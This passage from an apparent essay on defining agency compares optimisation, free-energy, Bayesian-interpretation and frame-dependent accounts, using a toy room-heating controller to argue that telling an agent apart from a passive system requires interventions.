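Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and a model of it, rather than a property of the system alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts this relativity but not their scepticism, arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated objectives. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* likewise argues that we can judge whether a system has a meaningful goal only relative to some chosen principle, and leaves open how to choose it.

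These positions are closer than they look, because Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if their users state the assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. Two engineers who agree on the reference, the utility and the disturbances will both get 0.125 nats per hour for the room's controller. If one of them instead uses a heater that is off as the reference, they will get different numbers, but they can trace the difference to that choice.

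## Definitions of agency that start from the dynamics

The definitions so far start from decisions and utilities, and each needed modifying before it applied to the heated room. Some researchers start instead from how a system's state changes over time, and look for patterns of change that count as agency. A differential equation already describes how a state changes, so this approach might avoid those modifications.

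Two rooms make a good test. One has thin walls and a heater stuck at its usual setting, and it loses a deviation at a rate of a = 2 per hour. The other is the heated room, with a = 1 and the controller U = −X. Both follow

dX = −2X dt + dW

so with the same disturbances they have exactly the same temperatures. As before, an observer who sees only the temperature cannot tell them apart.

Recording the controller's output may not help either. Suppose the thin-walled room contains a control unit that is disconnected from the heater but still reads the thermometer and shows −X on its dial. The records of the two dials then match as well. Only an intervention reveals the difference. For example, holding both dials at 0 for an hour slows the return to the target only in the controlled room.

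### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from any starting point in the valley. A satellite is not, because a push leaves it in a new orbit, and neither is a capped bottle of water, because a molecule that gets out doesn't tend to return.

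The definition applies to the whole system, so it doesn't require identifying which part does the optimising. Flint's example is a tree, which can grow back after someone cuts through its trunk. It makes little sense to divide the tree into an optimiser and a part being optimised.

By this definition, both rooms are optimising systems. If the target is any temperature within one degree of X = 0, each room spends about 95% of its time there and returns from any starting point. The wiki page *Defining optimization* calls simple cases like this "boring optimization" and notes that most attempted definitions include them.

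Flint also compares optimising systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large. Here the rooms differ. The table shows how fast each returns to its target after a change to the walls or the controller:

| Change | Thin-walled room, per hour | Controlled room, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Open a window, which adds 1 to a | 3 | 3 |
| Halve the heat loss through the walls | 1 | 1.5 |
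| Insulate the walls perfectly | 0 | 1 |
| Hold the dial at 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reverse the sign of the controller's rule | 2 | 0 |

The controlled room is more robust to changes in its walls but less robust to changes in its electronics. Flint describes the same trade-off for a robot that keeps a ball at the bottom of a valley. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier, but one wrong sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the top.

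Systems can also be compared by their retargetability, which is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing one number in the controller's memory changes the temperature at which its room settles, whereas the thin-walled room would need a change in the weather. Kenton and colleagues object that this still doesn't identify the agent, because intervening on almost any variable changes where a system ends up. Flint's requirement that the change be tiny helps, but someone has to decide what counts as tiny.

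Ordinary disturbances are enough to show that a room returns to its target. To fill in the rest of the table, an engineer has to change the walls or the controller, so Flint's finer distinctions depend on interventions.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle concerns systems that keep their form despite noise. It divides a system and its surroundings into four groups of states. In a heating system, the temperature X would be external, the thermometer reading S sensory, the controller's memory M internal, and the heater's output U active. The memory and the temperature affect each other only through the thermometer and the heater.

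The sensory and active states are supposed to form a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables such that, once we know them, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. The principle says that a system with a blanket will look as if its internal states held beliefs about the external ones. The surprise of a blanket state s is −log p(s), which is high for rare states. Free energy is an upper limit on it:

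F = −log p(s) + divergence of q from p(external states | s)

Here q is the belief that the internal states encode. Lowering F by changing q brings the belief closer to what Bayes' theorem would give. Supporters of the principle claim that the internal and active states move, at least on average, in a direction that lowers F. If so, any lasting thing with a boundary would behave like a reasoner, without any assumption that it has a goal.

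Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that the literature on the principle uses "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. The first is that the internal and external states do not appear in each other's drift in the equations. The second is that the internal and external states are independent given the blanket under the long-run probabilities. They prove by counterexample that neither condition implies the other.

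The heating system can show the gap. Let the four quantities follow

dX = (−X + U) dt + dW₁

dS = (−S + X) dt + dW₂

dM = (−M + S) dt + dW₃

dU = (−U − M) dt + dW₄

with independent noises. X and M don't appear in each other's equations, and in the long run they are independent given S and U. But if the draughts in the room become twice as strong, so that 2dW₁ replaces dW₁, X and M have a correlation of −0.11 given S and U. The wiring is the same, but the blanket of probabilities has gone.

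In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied linear SDEs with weak influences between the parts and found that few of them meet the principle's requirements. A one-way loop like this one can keep its blanket if the influences are weak, but it fails another requirement. A noisy system's average motion has one part that pulls it toward more probable states and another that circulates among equally probable ones. The derivation requires this circulation to stay within each group of states, and they show that this forces the influences between groups to be symmetric, so a thermometer could respond to the room's temperature only if it also affected that temperature.

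Biehl and colleagues similarly find that if the system meets the condition on its equations and has no such circulation, the sensory states cannot directly affect the internal ones and the active states cannot directly affect the external ones. In a heating system, the controller could not read its thermometer and the heater could not warm the room. This is a serious problem for using the principle to detect controllers.

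Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of these observations are correct but none undermines the principle. Later versions of the principle allow circulation between sensory and external states, and between active and internal states. They still don't cover the heating system, which also needs the heater to affect the room and the thermometer to affect the memory.

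Later versions also let the belief depend on the most likely internal state given the blanket, rather than on the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues point out that the blanket alone then determines the belief, so it is unclear in what sense the internal states hold it. In the heating system, the thermometer and the heater would determine the "belief" regardless of what was in the controller's memory.

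Aguilera and colleagues also object that the average motion over all the occasions when the blanket was in a certain state leaves out how the system got there this time. They compare the claim about averages to saying that a population's actions maximise fitness on average, which tells us little about what one animal will do next.

Bruineberg and colleagues make a more philosophical criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They argue that the mathematics alone does not justify treating a Markov blanket as a physical boundary between a system and the world, as some supporters of the free energy principle do. A Markov blanket was originally a feature of a statistical model that analysts used to identify which variables they could ignore.

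The two rooms support the criticism. Their temperatures and dials have the same joint probabilities, so a blanket defined only from probabilities cannot distinguish the rooms. A blanket defined from the equations can, because the dial affects the temperature only in the controlled room. But the records fit both −2X and −X + U, so the analyst must already know which equation is causal.

The free energy principle is more useful for building agents than for identifying them. These criticisms do not apply to programs that engineers design to minimise free energy, as Biehl and colleagues say explicitly of their own criticism.

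### Reading a machine's state as a belief

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Virgo, Biehl and McGregor use an interpretation map, which assigns to each state of a machine a probability distribution over some hidden part of the world. The map is consistent if, after every possible input, the distribution assigned to the machine's new state is the one Bayes' theorem gives by updating the old distribution on that input. The model of the world used in these updates doesn't have to be accurate. In *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs* (2023), Biehl and Virgo add goals by requiring that the machine's actions also be the best ones given its beliefs and some reward. An agent is then a system together with such an interpretation.

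Their machines move in steps, but the Kalman–Bucy filter gives a continuous-time example. A controller that sees the temperature exactly has nothing to infer, so replace it in both rooms with a unit that has a noisy sensor. The sensor's accumulated signal is Y, with dY = X dt plus noise, and the unit's memory m follows

dm = −3m dt + dY

The dial shows −m. This unit has at least two consistent interpretations:

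| | As a spectator | As a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed heat loss a | 2 | 1 |
| Assumed effect of the dial | none | heats the room with strength 1 |
| Assumed sensor noise, variance per hour | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Belief about X when the memory is m | mean m, variance 1/5 | mean m, variance 1/3 |
| Why showing −m is optimal | no setting makes any difference | it minimises the average of X² + U²/3 |

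The memory changes exactly as Bayes' theorem requires under both interpretations, and examining the unit alone can't show whether it is controlling a room or watching one. Measuring the sensor's noise would favour one interpretation, but the other could still describe a unit with a false belief about its sensor. Somebody has to turn the dial to find out which assumed world is the real one.

Even finding the interpretations takes some experimenting, because consistency depends on how the machine responds to every possible input, including those that never occur in normal use. An engineer without the circuit diagram would have to feed the sensor false signals. Interpretation maps are most useful when the machine's workings are known and the question is which beliefs its states could represent.

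### Agency relative to a frame

The unit with two interpretations illustrates a more general claim. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that any judgement about whether a system has agency depends on four choices: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables determine whether it is the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

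Boundaries can move, as when a person uses a stick to feel their way and the stick becomes almost part of the person. Goals are too easy to attribute, since one could say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting 20 degrees. The paper argues this philosophically and leaves a formal proof to future work.

It relies on Kenton and colleagues for the choice of causal variables, and they say the same about their own method. If a model leaves out a decision, the algorithm instead labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions. They add that the level of detail may determine whether an analyst finds any agents. An analyst who leaves out the dial has the same model for both rooms.

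As with scores for goal-directedness, this doesn't make agency a matter of opinion, because engineers who agree to include the dial will also agree on what holding it at 0 should do, and an experiment can test whether they are right.

The time scale is also part of the frame. Suppose the controlled room's heater takes about a minute to respond to the controller. Someone who studies the room over hours can treat the response as immediate, drop the heater from the model, and write dX = −2X dt + dW. The −2X term then combines the controller's effect with that of the walls. The time scale also affects what counts as adaptation, since the learning controller in the adaptation test looked fixed after an hour and adaptive after a few days.

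Time scale therefore affects two of the paper's four choices, and adding it as a fifth seems unnecessary. But the choice of time scale is less arbitrary than the others. An analyst can work out what happens over hours from the equations for minutes, but can't work out what happened within a minute from the equation for hours. The analyst can also report the result for a range of time scales instead of choosing one.

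### Looking for agency inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this relativity makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. They divide systems into three classes. Class I systems respond only to the present input, Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule, and Class III systems follow a rule that changes in response to their own past outputs. Only Class III systems can be agents, although not all of them are.

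By these definitions, U = −X belongs to Class I, the integral controller to Class II and the learning controller to Class III. However, the learning controller's gain follows a fixed equation, so the controller moves to Class II if we count the gain as part of the memory. The paper's own examples are also hard to place. It puts on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is another name for on/off control.

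Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that treating a system as if it had goals may predict its behaviour but cannot explain what starts an action. To explain that, they look for a causal mechanism with two levels. The lower level consists of physical quantities x, such as the strengths of connections between neurons, which determine a set of functions at the higher level. If that were all, the higher level would have no influence of its own, because the physical quantities alone would determine everything that happened.

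They therefore add a list c that selects an equation the functions should satisfy, for example that two functions must give the same result in either order. Feedback adjusts x until the equation holds, while c changes according to a law P of its own:

next x = p(x, error in the equation that c selects)

next c = P(c, other influences)

A change in c starts an action, and they identify the law P with the "I" that acts. Neither room has such a mechanism, because the goal of U = −X never changes.

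This is a useful question to ask about a machine whose code we can read, because answering it shows where a change of goal begins. It is less convincing as a definition of agency, because the list c has to be stored somewhere. If we include that storage in the physical description, x and c together follow a single law and the second level disappears. The division into levels is therefore another choice of variables.

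Very simple machines also seem to satisfy the equations. Suppose a heating system has three radiators. A built-in clock selects which two must give out the same heat, and feedback adjusts their valves. The valve settings are x, the pair that must match is c, and the clock supplies P.

Ohmura and colleagues fairly include the adaptation test among approaches that model agents from outside, but the test does more than predict behaviour, because the experimenter changes what the actions do. Their own theory also needs interventions. They say that someone could change c without directly changing x, which might allow causal inference, but that it is unclear how to do this in a real brain.

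### Repairing the causal definitions or replacing them

None of these alternatives can distinguish the two rooms using only ordinary records of the temperature and the dial. Each needs an intervention, or causal equations that only an intervention could confirm. Definitions that start from the dynamics therefore still require a definition of intervention. For a system with a known output, such as a heater setting, it seems better to repair the causal definitions.

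The causal definitions do not fully separate the rooms either. Under them, only the controlled room's dial influences the temperature, but neither room contains an agent by the adaptation test, because U = −X is a fixed rule. Including the designers would make the controlled room part of an agent, but the same would be true of the thin-walled room if an architect had chosen its walls to keep the temperature steady.

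Flint's definition is the better starting point when nobody knows where the agent ends and its environment begins, as with a tree, or a building where the walls, the occupants and several controllers all affect the temperature. An engineer can first check whether the building returns to a target temperature, then identify which parts it needs to do so, and finally check whether any of those parts adapts.

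The first intervention can be quick. Turning the dial to 5 for an hour warms the controlled room by 3.2 degrees on average and leaves the thin-walled room's average unchanged. Random disturbances typically move either temperature by only 0.5 to 0.7 degrees in that time, so one trial is usually enough. Finding out whether a controller would change its rule can take days.
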